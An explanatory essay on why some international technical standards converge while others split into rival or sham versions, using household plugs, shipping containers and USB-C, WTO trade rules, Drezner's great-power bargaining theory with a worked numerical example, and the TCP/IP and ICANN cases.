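# Why some international technical standards harmonise while others split into rival or sham versions

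## What international standards are and how they bind

International standards are documented rules or specifications that firms, engineers and governments in many countries share, such as the dimensions of a shipping container, the format of an image file or the steps of a safety audit. States settle on a single standard for some subjects, but for others a few powerful states write one and press it on the rest, rival camps keep competing standards, or governments agree on a text that changes nothing. Most standards begin as voluntary documents, but a firm that ignores some standards can lose its customers or its right to sell.

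Household electrical plugs never converged on one design. An article from the University of Florida counts 15 types in use around the world. *How standards ensure safety of world's plugs and sockets* (2025), from Estonia's national standards body, EVS, attributes this mostly to history. Homes first used electricity mainly for lighting, and when appliances spread in the early twentieth century, each country designed a plug for its own needs. The Second World War interrupted early work on a common design, and by the 1950s most countries had wired their buildings around a national system.

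The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, still tried. The IEC (1986) published a standard for a plug for 200 to 250 volt systems, hoping many countries would adopt it as their national standard. Bjorn Folcker, who chaired the responsible committee, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Plugging Into New Electrical Standard Is Tough* (1994), that "everyone was in favor of the universal system, provided it was their own." By then CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, had proposed a competing two-pin plug that would not have worked with sockets in Italy, Switzerland, Britain or Ireland. British critics thought it looked suspiciously French and German, and British plug makers said they would have to invest heavily to catch up with continental firms. But German and Belgian plug makers also opposed the plan, so national advantage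 cannot be the whole explanation.

Cost also counted against a common plug. CENELEC had at first estimated that conversion would cost its 18 member countries $125 billion, and judged it not worth the money. In 2017 an Italian citizen asked the European Commission for a single EU plug, and the REFIT Platform, a panel that advised the Commission on simplifying EU law, reviewed the request. Its *Opinion on the submission by a citizen on Plugs and Sockets* (2017) gives estimates of €100 billion in costs, some 700,000 tons of electrical waste, and a transition of more than 75 years in which old and new sockets would exist side by side. The panel advised against the change because the gain would be small: it considered every existing national system safe, and a traveller needs only an adaptor. By then, only South Africa had adopted the IEC plug unchanged, and Brazil had adopted a modified version.

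EVS denies, with some justification, that any of this is a failure of standardisation. The IEC also publishes a separate series of standards that covers the safety and testing of plugs but not their shape. Countries with incompatible plugs still follow international standards for voltage specifications, insulation requirements and test methods.

Unlike the plug, the shipping container became a worldwide standard. In the mid-1950s Malcom McLean, an American trucking entrepreneur, standardised a steel box that could move between truck, train and ship without being unpacked. He licensed his patents for free to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which in 1965 fixed the box's dimensions, strength, stacking rules and locks. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) estimates that containers cut shipping costs by at least 25 percent and raised trade between pairs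 of industrial countries by nearly 800 percent over 20 years, compared with 45 percent for bilateral free trade agreements. Trade grew for many reasons in those decades, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The container succeeded where the plug did not partly because of what kind of standard each one is, who writes such standards, and what makes anyone follow them.

### Products, processes and tests

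The World Bank's *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively*, part of the same development report, defines a standard as a codified solution, meant for repeated use, that several parties recognise. A rule of thumb does not qualify, because nobody has written it down. ISO and the IEC also require the people who write a standard to reach consensus on it. The World Bank omits that condition because industry associations and governments issue many important standards without consensus.

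Trade lawyers use "standard" only for voluntary specifications and call a binding rule a "technical regulation". The World Bank uses "standard" for both, which is convenient because a voluntary specification can become binding without any change of wording.

A product standard fixes the properties of a thing, such as the size of a container or the signals that a Wi-Fi device sends. A process standard fixes how an organisation works. ISO 9001 covers how a company manages quality, tracks defects and handles complaints, whatever it makes. A test standard fixes how to check whether a product or process has a given property. The World Bank compares measurement standards to a ruler and quality standards to a mark on the ruler. Two countries can agree on the mark and still measure differently. An electronic device with the EU's CE mark cannot go on sale in China until it also meets the requirements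 for China's own mark, the CCC. The two marks involve different technical standards, tests, factory audits and follow-up inspections, and the maker pays for both.

Standards also differ in whether they need enforcement. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) separates network standards from enforced ones. A network standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it. For example, a phone that can call every other phone is more useful than one that can call only its own model. Firms keep to such a standard out of self-interest once it exists. An enforced standard deals with harm to others. A factory saves money by ignoring a pollution limit whatever its competitors do, so the limit holds only if a regulator, a customer or an auditor makes ignoring it expensive.

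Cihon infers that a safety process for basic AI research is unlikely to become standard without deliberate effort, because the research happens so far from any ordinary sale. A universal plug belongs to the other category, since nobody would need to police it, but that does not help countries move from fifteen designs to one.

### Who writes them

The members of ISO and the IEC are national standards bodies. Governments designate these bodies, but *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) explains that some are government agencies and others are independent. In the United States, a private nonprofit, the American National Standards Institute, coordinates an industry-led system, while in China a state agency runs the system and organises the companies that do the drafting. National bodies send experts to a technical committee, the experts negotiate a draft, and the national bodies then comment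 and vote on it. Consensus in these organisations does not require unanimity, and Cihon notes that small changes to a draft are often enough to secure it. Since 1987 ISO and the IEC have run a joint committee for information technology, which has published some 3,000 standards, including the JPEG image format, and now has a subcommittee for AI.

Other bodies have different members:

- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency for telecommunications, and governments are its members.
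- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association. Individual engineers and firms, not countries, write its standards, which include Ethernet and Wi-Fi.
- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the protocols of the internet. Engineers take part as individuals, and there are no national delegations.
- Treaty bodies set standards in fields that states have placed under an international agreement. The International Civil Aviation Organization does so for air travel and the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear safety.

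A standard can also come from a single company. Adobe developed the PDF format as its own technology, and ISO later adopted it. In fast-moving industries, firms often form private consortia instead of going to ISO, because a process open to everyone takes longer and, as the World Bank warns, can dilute the standard's purpose.

Formal openness does not produce equal influence. Kerry reports that bodies from EU member states hold a majority of the secretariat positions in ISO and the IEC, while the World Bank finds that developing countries sit on average on less than a third of ISO's technical committees. Attendance takes money and expert time. People disagree about how far this skews the results. Participants have told Kerry that Chinese attempts to game the process mostly failed because the committees weeded out weak proposals. That is weaker evidence about how committees choose between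 two sound proposals, as in the quarrel over the European plug. Cihon concedes that technical reasoning can support several versions of a standard, each with different winners.

### From voluntary text to obligation

ISO, the IEC and the IEEE cannot compel anyone to use their standards. Others can, most directly by referring to a standard in law. For example, a legislature can set a general duty to make electrical wiring safe, and the regulator can point to a standard for details such as the thickness of cable insulation. If the statute itself specified the thickness, it would be out of date once a new material gave the same protection at, say, half the thickness. The World Bank regards referring to standards in this way as good regulatory practice. The reference may make the standard compulsory, or it may make the standard one accepted way of meeting the duty. EU law often does the latter.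 A product that meets an "EU harmonised standard", which is a European standard written at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the matching law.

Governments sometimes turn to law when voluntary efforts fall short. In 2009 people in the EU used half a billion mobile phones with more than 30 types of charger, according to ECOS (2020), an environmental group that works on standards. That year the European Commission brought the main manufacturers to a voluntary agreement, and the number of port types fell. The Commission still judged the result insufficient, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU member states propose USB-C as universal charging port for mobile devices*, and the EU moved to a binding rule with USB-C as the common port. EUbusiness reports that the EU expected consumers to save €250 million a year on unnecessary chargers. The EU's advisers rejected doing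 the same for plugs, and the difference is probably partly that people replace a phone every few years but hardly ever replace a wall socket.

Governments can use public procurement to promote a standard without a general law requiring it. If a government buys only goods that meet the standard, suppliers may still ignore it, but they can't win the contract. South Korea created a national certification mark in 1961 and gave products carrying it preference in government purchasing. The World Bank credits this preference with driving firms to adopt the mark.

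Private buyers can also make a standard binding by writing it into a contract, where it has the same force as any other clause. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all adopted ISO's data-security standards for their cloud services, whose customers can hardly inspect the data centres themselves. Insurers can also encourage compliance by charging less to firms that meet a standard.

All of this depends on some proof of compliance, usually a certificate from an outside auditor. The certificate itself can be valuable to a firm. ISO 14001, a process standard for environmental management, had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although the process can cost more than $100,000 per facility. Cihon attributes its spread to the reputation that certified firms gain with regulators, but adds that it has not solved the larger environmental problems. The expense is a serious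 barrier for poorer countries. The World Bank puts the cost of compliance and certification at up to $425,000 per firm in low- and middle-income countries.

### The World Trade Organization's rule

Trade law also limits how far governments can depart from international standards. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade came into force with the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 1 January 1995. According to the WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014), the agreement aims to keep regulations, standards, testing and certification from creating unnecessary obstacles to trade. The central duty, in Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, applies when a member needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or soon will. The member must then use that standard, or its relevant parts, as a basis for the regulation, unless the standard would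 be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching the member's legitimate objective.

Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that wants to regulate a product's safety must first check whether an international standard covers the subject. If it follows the standard in pursuit of a legitimate objective such as health or national security, the agreement presumes that the regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If it departs from the standard, another member can challenge it in a WTO dispute, and the government needs an argument for why the standard would not have achieved the regulation's objective. The agreement's code of good practice extends a similar duty to bodies that write voluntary national standards.

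The exception is wide, though its form has changed. The earlier 1979 code, as reproduced by Lexaris, let a party set aside an international standard that was inappropriate for that party, for reasons such as national security, deceptive practices, health, the environment, climate, geography or technology. Under the present wording, the test is whether the standard is appropriate to the member's objective. Members still choose their own objectives, and the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* affirms their right to protect health, safety and the environment. The agreement also doesn't list the bodies whose standards count as international. The WTO has adopted six principles for developing such standards, including openness and consensus, and more than one organisation can claim to satisfy them.

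National requirements have multiplied despite the rule. According to the World Bank, nontariff measures, such as mandatory standards and labelling rules, affected about 15 percent of world trade in the late 1990s and affect nearly 90 percent today. The increase means that the content of international standards now matters to far more exporters than when the agreement began. It does not prove that members disregard Article 2.4, because some of the measures follow international standards.

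### Public goods and adjustment costs

Two terms from economics help to explain why states want common standards and why they resist them. The first, a public good, is a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did not pay for it, and that one user does not use up. For example, computers contact the time service of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology more than 40 billion times a day to set their clocks, and one computer's use does not limit anyone else's. People are tempted to wait for somebody else to provide such goods. The World Bank describes the same temptation among firms, where a common standard for data exchange may help a whole industry but no single company will pay its engineers to write it.

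An adjustment cost is what a state and its firms lose by changing their existing rules to fit a common standard. India's was large when it standardised its measures after independence. A survey in 1950 found 143 systems for measuring weight in its rural areas and 180 for measuring land. The government adopted the metric system in 1956 and made it mandatory by 1962, which required new technical standards, teaching materials in many languages and revised school curriculums. India's government could order the change and spread the expense over the whole country. No authority can do this across states, and a state whose own standard becomes the common one has little or nothing to change.

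## The theory of four outcomes

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, bases his theory of international regulation on how the gains from a common standard compare with the costs of adjusting to it. He developed the theory in two articles, *The Global Governance of the Internet* (Drezner, 2004) and *Globalization, harmonization, and competition* (Drezner, 2005), and a book, *All Politics Is Global*, which opens with the chapter *Bringing the Great Powers Back In* (Drezner, 2007). He concludes that a few governments with very large markets decide whether the world gets a common standard that works, while other states and organisations mostly affect how it comes about.

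Drezner was arguing against scholars who thought that globalisation was taking control of regulation away from states. Some expected a "race to the bottom", in which companies move to the countries with the laxest rules and other governments relax their own rules to keep them. Others expected nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) to become too influential for states to ignore. In an essay for Cato Unbound, an online magazine that hosts debates, Drezner objects that both groups predict convergence everywhere. Rules on data privacy, stem-cell research, global warming and genetically modified food had converged very little, and neither theory can explain why states agreed on some subjects and not on others.

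### Unequal players in a coordination game

Drezner starts from a game that economists call the "battle of the sexes". A couple are planning an evening out, and one prefers the opera while the other prefers a boxing match. Both would rather go to either event together than go out alone, so they have a reason to agree despite their different preferences.

Two states with different rules for the same product are in a similar position. Suppose a common rule is worth 3 to the state that already has it and 1 to the state that must change, while separate rules are worth 0 to both. Each state would rather adopt the other's rule than have no common rule, but would prefer that the other change. Both therefore have a reason to legislate early, because once one state has fixed its rule, the other must choose between 1 and 0. If both legislate early, they may end up with no common rule. The quarrel over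 the European plug partly fits this description.

States with large markets have more influence over standards than states with small ones. An exporter has to meet the rules of the place where it sells. It can abandon a small market whose rules are expensive to meet, but it usually cannot afford to abandon a very large one. Making several versions of a product is also expensive, so many firms build everything to the rules of their largest market, which gives them a reason to want other governments to adopt the same rules.

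Drezner therefore treats market size as bargaining power. In his theory, a great power is a jurisdiction whose market is large enough that others follow its rules. In 2007 he counted two, the United States and the European Union. According to Jonathan Bach's review of *All Politics Is Global* (2007), each had a market of more than $10 trillion, and together they accounted for 41 percent of world imports. Drezner has since added China.

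If a single market dominates, its rules can spread without negotiation. Jeremy Rabkin, a law professor who replied to Drezner in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, cites David Vogel's book *Trading Up*. The book showed that California could impose stricter environmental and safety standards than other states without driving business away, because producers would not give up so large a market. In practice, California's standards often became national ones. Political scientists call this the California effect. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, calls the same process the "Brussels effect" when the EU's rules spread abroad.

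The Delaware effect works in the opposite direction. A company can register in Delaware and do business elsewhere, so a state with permissive company law can attract firms and push other states to loosen their own laws. California's product rules are harder to avoid because they apply to whatever a firm sells there, wherever it has its head office. Drezner's theory mainly concerns cases where two or more markets are so large that none can set the rule for the others.

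### Why a great power may refuse to adjust

Some rules cost so much to change that a state does better without an agreement. The battle of the sexes game leaves this possibility out, because in it any agreement is better than none. One example is the common household plug that the EU's advisers rejected.

To explain where such costs come from, Drezner borrows from Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. A group that dislikes a new rule can leave, for example by moving production abroad or going into another business, or it can stay and use its political voice by lobbying, protesting or supporting the opposition. People who can't easily leave, such as farmers, whose fields can't be moved, put more effort into politics than those who can, such as investment bankers who can move some of their trading to another city. In this account, as Bach explains, voice also hurts a government more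 than exit does, because the people who stay can withdraw their support.

Great powers should therefore find agreement hardest on rules about land, labour and consumer products. Drezner concludes, paradoxically, that the least globalised parts of a great power's economy do most to shape what it wants from global rules. Globalisation raises the gain from a common standard, because more goods cross borders. In his Cato Unbound essay, Drezner cites an OECD estimate that standards and regulations affected about $4 trillion of traded goods. But he thinks globalisation hardly reduces the cost of adjusting, so more trade alone does not make agreement more likely.

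### The four outcomes

In Drezner's theory, the outcome depends on whether the great powers have a "bargaining core", the set of standards they all prefer to having no agreement. For example, two great powers might be negotiating a limit on pesticide residue. If both would accept any limit between 2 and 3 milligrams, that range is the core. If one insists on less than 2 and the other on more than 3, there is no core.

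Bach quotes the book's central claim, that a core is "a necessary and sufficient condition for effective global governance". If this is right, no campaign by smaller states or NGOs can produce a working standard without a core, and nobody else can stop the great powers once they have one. A single clear exception would refute the claim, but Bach reports that Drezner found none. In the cases he studied, no international organisation or coalition of NGOs had successfully promoted or prevented a global regulation unless the great powers also had a core.

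Smaller states can still block a proposal in an organisation where every country has a say. The great powers can respond by forum-shopping, or choosing the international body most likely to produce the standard they want. After the financial crises of the 1990s, for example, the United States and the EU wanted stricter financial regulation, but financial firms in developing countries faced high costs in meeting it. The two great powers had weighted votes in the established financial institutions, which nonetheless had a strong custom of deciding by consensus. Drezner says this is why the United States and the EU turned to bodies with limited membership, such as the Financial Stability Forum.

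According to Drezner, resistance from developing countries changed the venue but had little effect on the content. The book also treats venue and content separately, with a chapter on regulatory outcomes followed by one called *A Typology of Global Governance Processes*.

According to Milton Mueller's summary of Drezner's typology in the Internet Governance Project's *drezner muffs internet governance* (2007), the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree and on where the other states stand. Mueller rejects Drezner's account of internet protocols and domain names.

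| | Other states are close to a great power's position | Other states are far from every great power's position |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers have a bargaining core | Harmonised standard: the great powers and most other states accept one standard | Club standard: the great powers agree on a standard in a body of limited membership and press it on reluctant outsiders |
| Great powers have no bargaining core | Rival standards: two or more standards compete, each backed by a great power and its followers | Sham standard: states agree on a text without enforceable content, while real regulation stays national |

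Drezner's examples include the internet's technical protocols (a harmonised standard), the Financial Action Task Force's money-laundering rules (a club standard), genetically modified crops (rival standards) and online content (a sham standard).

When great powers fail to agree on a standard, they compete for allies, because a standard becomes more valuable as more states use it. Drezner expects this competition to produce strong convergence, but around rival standards instead of a single one.

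Kal Raustiala, a law professor who took part in the Cato Unbound debate, describes sham standards as so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect. It is not obvious why anyone would negotiate such a standard, but Bach suggests that vague standards can satisfy political constituencies that want to see action.

The table does not show the gain from a common standard, although the theory began with it. Two great powers have a core, and so "agree" in the table's sense, when a common standard is worth more to each of them than the adjustment it requires. The same difference in rules may therefore prevent agreement on one subject but not on another where the gain is larger. The position of other states then determines whether the result is a harmonised or a club standard if there is a core, or rival or sham standards if there is none.

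### A worked example

The following illustration, which is not Drezner's own, puts numbers on these three variables. Each possible version of a standard is a point on a line, and each state's position is the rule it already has. Every state gets the same benefit, B, from adopting a shared standard s, but loses an amount equal to its distance from s. A state at position x therefore gains B − |s − x|. Without a deal, every state gains 0, so a state accepts any standard that gives it at least 0.

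Suppose each great power will move at most B from its own position, and B is 4. A great power at position 4 will accept anything from 0 to 8, and one at position 6 will accept anything from 2 to 10. Their bargaining core is the overlap, from 2 to 8. Two great powers have a core if the gap between their positions is at most 2B, which is 8 in this example.

| Great powers at | Other states at | Standards on offer | Gain to each other state from the nearest standard | Outcome |
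|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 3 and 7 | 5 | 2 and 2 | Harmonised |
| 4 and 6 | 12 and 15 | 5 | −3 and −6 | Club |
| 0 and 10 | 1, 2, 9 and 11 | 0 and 10 | 3, 2, 3 and 3 | Rival |
| 0 and 10 | −8, 18 and 25 | 0 and 10 | −4, −4 and −11 | Sham |

Great powers at 4 and 6 can agree on a standard at 5, where each gains 3. States at 3 and 7 also gain, so they join without pressure.

States at 12 and 15 would lose 3 and 6 by adopting the same standard. The great powers can still bring them in by making exclusion worse than adoption, for example by closing their markets to products that don't comply. The penalty for staying out must be at least 3 for the first state and 6 for the second. The great powers could also move the standard closer to the outsiders. At s = 8, the state at 12 would break even and have no reason to refuse, but the great power at 4 would gain nothing and the one at 6 would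 gain only 2. The great powers will probably prefer coercion unless it would hurt them substantially too.

Great powers at 0 and 10 are too far apart to have a core, so each keeps its own standard. The states at 1 and 2 join the power at 0, and the states at 9 and 11 join the power at 10. A standard that only part of the world uses is probably worth less than 4, but every follower is within 2 of its great power, so a benefit of at least 2 is enough to hold both groups together.

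When the other states stand at −8, 18 and 25, none of them follows either great power. Pressure is also likely to be less effective than it was for the club, because a state that loses access to one large market can still sell in the other. The five states can still sign a text that requires nothing, since signing it leaves none of them worse off.

If B rises to 6 and every state's position stays the same, the great powers at 0 and 10 can bridge a gap of up to 12, so they can agree on any standard from 4 to 6. If they choose 5, the states at 1, 2 and 9 gain and the state at 11 breaks even, so a harmonised standard replaces the rival ones. The states at −8, 18 and 25 would still lose 7, 7 and 14 by adopting it. For them, a club standard replaces the sham one, provided that the great powers can impose penalties that large.

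A higher cost of adjustment narrows the gap that two great powers can bridge. If each unit of distance costs c instead of 1, the widest gap they can bridge falls from 2B to 2B/c. Plugs roughly fit this case, because even a small change in design means replacing the sockets in every building.

The club example also shows why a new great power makes agreement harder. A bargaining core has to be acceptable to all the great powers, so adding one can shrink the core but never enlarge it. Suppose the outsider at 15 becomes a great power. It is 11 away from the great power at 4, so the core disappears. The newcomer can keep its own standard, and the state at 12, which the club had to coerce, now gains 1 by following that standard. The club standard now has a rival, although no state has changed its preferences. In the Cato Unbound debate, Drezner accepted that the rise of Asia would make agreement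 harder by enlarging the group of great powers.

### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

In the worked example, a state benefits from the standard only if it adopts it. The same is true of what Cihon calls network standards, such as a phone standard. But a limit on air pollution also benefits countries that ignore it, because the wind carries cleaner air to them.

Abbott and Snidal's *International "Standards" and International Governance* (2000) bases its typology on the difference between coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas. In a coordination problem, each additional user makes the standard more useful to the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by breaking the rule whatever the others do, but all end up worse off if everyone breaks it. Abbott and Snidal associate the dilemma with ordinary externalities, which are harms or benefits to others from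 one party's conduct. *Typologies for Global Regulation & Governance*, from New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice (IILJ), links such dilemmas to public goods.

If the benefit in the earlier harmonised case (B = 4, s = 5) also reached states that don't comply, the great power at 4 would gain 3 by complying. If it cheated while the others complied, it would gain 4, because it would still receive the benefit and avoid its adjustment cost of 1. Every other state has the same incentive to cheat, but if they all do, nobody produces the benefit and they all get 0.

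A state will comply only if the penalty for cheating is at least as large as the cost it would save by cheating. The minimum penalty is therefore 1 for each great power and 2 for the states at 3 and 7. If nobody imposes these penalties, the states may sign a precise and sensible standard and then ignore it, so a sham can arise even when their preferences agree.

This calculation assumes that the benefit survives when one state cheats. That is reasonable for a small state but less so for a great power. Suppose cheating by the great power at 4 would reduce its own benefit from 4 to 2. It would lose 2 to save 1, so it would comply without any penalty. Large states may sometimes provide a public good because too little of it would exist without them.

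When a state can gain by breaking a standard, someone has to punish it for doing so. The great powers can close their markets to a small state, but no higher authority can punish the great powers. They have to monitor and punish each other, which is expensive, and their threats may not be credible. This limits Drezner's claim that a bargaining core is sufficient. A core may be enough for a coordination problem, in which a state that leaves mainly harms itself, but in a prisoner's dilemma the great powers also need some way to detect and punish violations.

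Abbott and Snidal add a second distinction, between physical or technological effects, such as smoke drifting across a border, and effects of government policy, such as a tax cut that draws investment away from a neighbouring country. Combining the two distinctions gives four situations, each of which typically calls for a different mix of private and public governance at the national, regional or global level. Their typology helps to explain who is suited to run a standard, whereas Drezner's concerns whether the most powerful governments will agree on one.

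### Florini's objection

Ann Florini, a scholar of global governance, argues in her Cato Unbound reply that actors other than the great powers matter much more than Drezner allows. She takes her evidence from one of his own cases, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS). Citing research by Susan Sell, she says that a handful of large American corporations began the campaign for the agreement because foreign firms were using their inventions without paying. The corporations won over American trade negotiators and then persuaded European companies to lobby their own governments. The great powers pressed TRIPS on everyone else only after companies had persuaded them to support it.

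Later events fit the theory less well. As AIDS spread through poor countries, public opinion turned against strict patents on medicines. Drug companies dropped a legal effort to stop South Africa from breaking their patents. Glaxo handed the rights to its AIDS medicines to a South African manufacturer. Merck offered Brazil such large discounts that buying the drugs was millions of dollars cheaper than making them. Florini concludes that pressure from civil society regulated these companies as much as formal rules did.

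Drezner accepts that the case may be an exception, but he thinks the campaign's effect faded. In 2001 the WTO's Doha Declaration confirmed that countries could relax patent rules to protect public health. The United States and the EU then worked to narrow this freedom, and the United States signed bilateral trade agreements with stricter patent rules than TRIPS.

He also doubts that activists can persuade a great power to change its position unless it is already inclined to. Groups that opposed genetically modified crops, for example, got what they wanted in Europe but failed in the United States. He does not expect voluntary codes to replace agreement between great powers either. In the Cato Unbound discussion he cites Aaron Chatterji and Siona Listokin, who point out that companies can pick the codes they like while consumers struggle to tell a strict code from a weak one.

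Florini does not deny that the United States got around Doha. But manufacturers of generic medicines in India and elsewhere still gained an important role that the United States had not wanted them to have. Raustiala agrees with most of Drezner's argument and thinks NGOs have fairly little influence on policy. But he isn't fully persuaded by Drezner's explanation of this case, that the American government changed its view of what national security required and activists made little difference.

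Florini's evidence counts most strongly against Drezner's statement that smaller states and nonstate actors "do not affect governance outcomes". Companies cut prices and gave up patent rights under pressure, which mattered to patients whatever later trade agreements contained. Her point about corporate lobbying is a weaker objection, because the theory already traces great powers' preferences to domestic interests. But it does mean that those preferences can change during a negotiation, so a forecast that treats them as fixed may be wrong even if the rest of the theory is right.

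### The risk of circular reasoning

The theory explains outcomes by preferences, which nobody can observe directly. If researchers infer those preferences from the outcomes, for example by concluding that the great powers must have disagreed because rival standards emerged, no outcome could count against the theory.

Drezner's account offers a partial answer because it implies that great powers with similar rules should agree more easily than those with very different ones, and existing rules can be checked before negotiations start. In *Transnational Feedbacks, Soft Law, and Preferences in Global Financial Regulation*, Newman and Posner test this prediction against the years before the 2008 financial crisis. American and European financial systems had long differed in how governments supervised firms, where firms found capital and who could enter the market. Given these differences, the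 two powers should have clashed, as they did over chemicals, data privacy and food safety. Instead, their preferences moved closer together and they cooperated extensively.

Newman and Posner attribute this to earlier international standards. Since the 1970s, regulators from the main markets had met in networks such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes non-binding rules for banks. EU politicians who wanted reform could not copy American law, because their opponents would accuse them of surrendering control to Washington, but those opponents could not agree on a European alternative. An international standard gave the reformers a finished set of rules that looked neutral, and adopting it brought the EU closer to the American position. In the worked example, this is like one great power moving from 10 to 7 while the other, B, stays at 0, so that the gap falls below 8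 and a core appears.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and internationally active banks supported Basel II, an agreement that let the largest banks use more flexible rules for their capital reserves. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, led the opposition. After regulators concluded the agreement internationally in 2004, its American supporters had a stronger case at home.

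This does not refute the whole theory. Drezner also says that the great powers' preferences on finance were aligned, because both wanted stricter rules after the crises of the 1990s, and he predicts that great powers with aligned preferences will cooperate. The prediction that failed was the earlier one, which inferred their preferences from existing rules. A forecast based on what banks wanted might also have failed since, as Drezner notes, financial firms in rich countries were hardly enthusiastic about the stricter standards. If he can choose his indicator of preferences after seeing the result, the theory is still circular.

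Drezner also studied only four cases in depth, which he chose to be difficult for his theory. Globalisation was supposed to be strongest in the internet and finance, while civil society had claimed victories on genetically modified crops and medicines. But Bach points out that the two great powers had coexisted for only twenty or thirty years and that all the cases were still developing. Mueller guesses that the model works 75 to 80 percent of the time, but gives no count to support the figure.

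A better test would use evidence available before the outcome. Existing laws show how far apart the great powers start, although these laws can mislead, as they did in finance. Negotiating mandates and replies to public consultations show what governments and firms asked for, but negotiators may exaggerate to win concessions. Advance cost estimates, such as CENELEC's for a common plug, are also useful. So is the share of the affected industry that cannot move abroad, a measure that follows directly from Drezner's argument. Other states' export destinations and votes in international bodies suggest which great power they will follow.

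The timing of this evidence matters because, according to Newman and Posner, an earlier standard may already have shaped a government's position by late in a negotiation. Researchers should also decide in advance what would count as success. Changed laws, inspections and penalties for violations would be better signs than a published text, which sham standards also have.

Drezner did make one roughly testable forecast. When Florini challenged him in the same Cato Unbound debate to predict the future of climate regulation, he answered that he was pessimistic about progress unless China and India agreed to reduce their emissions, because their adjustment costs were even higher than those of the United States. He specified whose costs matter and how they affect progress. The forecast would be easier to test if he had also specified how large those costs were and what level of emissions cuts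 would prove him wrong.

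## Internet protocols and domain names

The internet's technical protocols, the rules networks use to exchange data, are Drezner's example of a harmonised standard. Nearly every network in the world can now exchange data using the same pair, the Transmission Control Protocol and the Internet Protocol (TCP/IP). Drezner attributes this to an agreement between the United States and the EU, but Milton Mueller, of the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, thinks it happened without one.

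### What TCP/IP does

A computer sending an email breaks it into small blocks called packets. The Internet Protocol puts the destination's numerical address on each packet, and machines called routers pass it from one network to the next. Packets can get lost or arrive in the wrong order, so the Transmission Control Protocol, which runs on the computers at either end, numbers the data, has the sender resend anything missing, and puts the message back together.

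The networks in between can work in any way, provided they can carry these packets. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the internet's engineers, gives the example of Starlink, whose satellites use their own routing system. The rest of the internet sends packets across Starlink as it would across any other network. So a network that joins the internet can keep most of its equipment, whereas a country that adopted a common plug would have to replace its sockets.

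### The contest with OSI

In 1975 an international group of researchers, including the American Vint Cerf and the Frenchman Louis Pouzin, submitted a packet design to the ITU committee that set telephone standards. According to *OSI*, a history in IEEE Spectrum, the committee's telecom engineers rejected it as risky and untested. Europe's telephone monopolies and IBM preferred "virtual circuits", which imitate a telephone call by setting up a connection before any data moves. Cerf gave up on international committees and joined ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Robert Kahn developed TCP/IP with a small community of contractors.

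Other members of the group turned to ISO. In 1977 British computer firms, with American and French support, proposed a full set of open network standards there. The project became Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Its framework divided networking into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top. General Motors, which had dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers using incompatible computers, was a leading supporter. The European Economic Community and governments across Europe, North America and Asia also backed OSI.

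The American government paid for TCP/IP but later backed OSI. In 1985 the National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department accepted the advice. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered government agencies to buy only OSI-compliant computers after August 1990. OSI lost to TCP/IP even though both great powers officially favoured it by the end of the 1980s.

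IEEE Spectrum blames OSI's open process. Anyone with an interest could take part, including IBM, whose representatives steered the discussion to suit the company. Computer and telecom engineers never agreed on whether to use virtual circuits, so they put both designs into the standard, which made it larger and more complicated. Meanwhile, ARPA had paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems such as Unix. On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting its network's old protocol, and contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. Companies could also use TCP/IP for free, while ISO charged for paper copies of the OSI standards.

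TCP/IP's dominance became evident around 1994, according to Maathuis and Smit in *The Battle Between Standards*. Hart's *Technology Standards* (2008) says this took Europe by surprise, but that the region adapted quickly and made a fairly smooth transition.

### ICANN and the fight over its control

The domain name system translates the names people use, such as example.org, into numerical addresses. The root, at the top of the system, lists who runs each ending, such as .org or .fr. If two competing roots disagreed, the same name could lead to different websites depending on which root a computer used. For many years an American engineer, Jon Postel, managed the assignment of names and numbers. That informal arrangement came under strain once names became valuable; business.com sold for $7.5 million in 1999.

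In 1998 the US government had a private nonprofit based in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), take over management of the domain name system. The Commerce Department kept oversight of ICANN by contract, which many governments disliked. *Internet Governance* (2015) reports that developing countries in particular grew impatient with ICANN's structure and some of its priorities.

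The dispute peaked at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the United Nations held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. European governments, which had accepted ICANN's creation, now openly criticised US control of it. The summit's final text, the Tunis Agenda, left ICANN in place and created a yearly forum with no power to make decisions. Unusually for a UN summit, the text does not rank governments above the other groups involved. As the Council on Foreign Relations points out, it defines internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles".

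The United States gave up its contractual oversight eleven years later. In 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would hand its role to the internet's users, engineers and firms, on the condition that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. The contract expired on 1 October 2016. Governments still advise ICANN through a committee, but none supervises it as the United States did.

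### Drezner's reading

In his Cato Unbound essay, Drezner says that the United States and the EU saw large benefits and low adjustment costs in coordinating on internet protocols and domain names, and that effective governance followed. They voluntarily left management to private actors. On this view, the engineers and nonprofits who run the internet make most of the decisions, but the United States and the EU wanted the coordination and can replace them.

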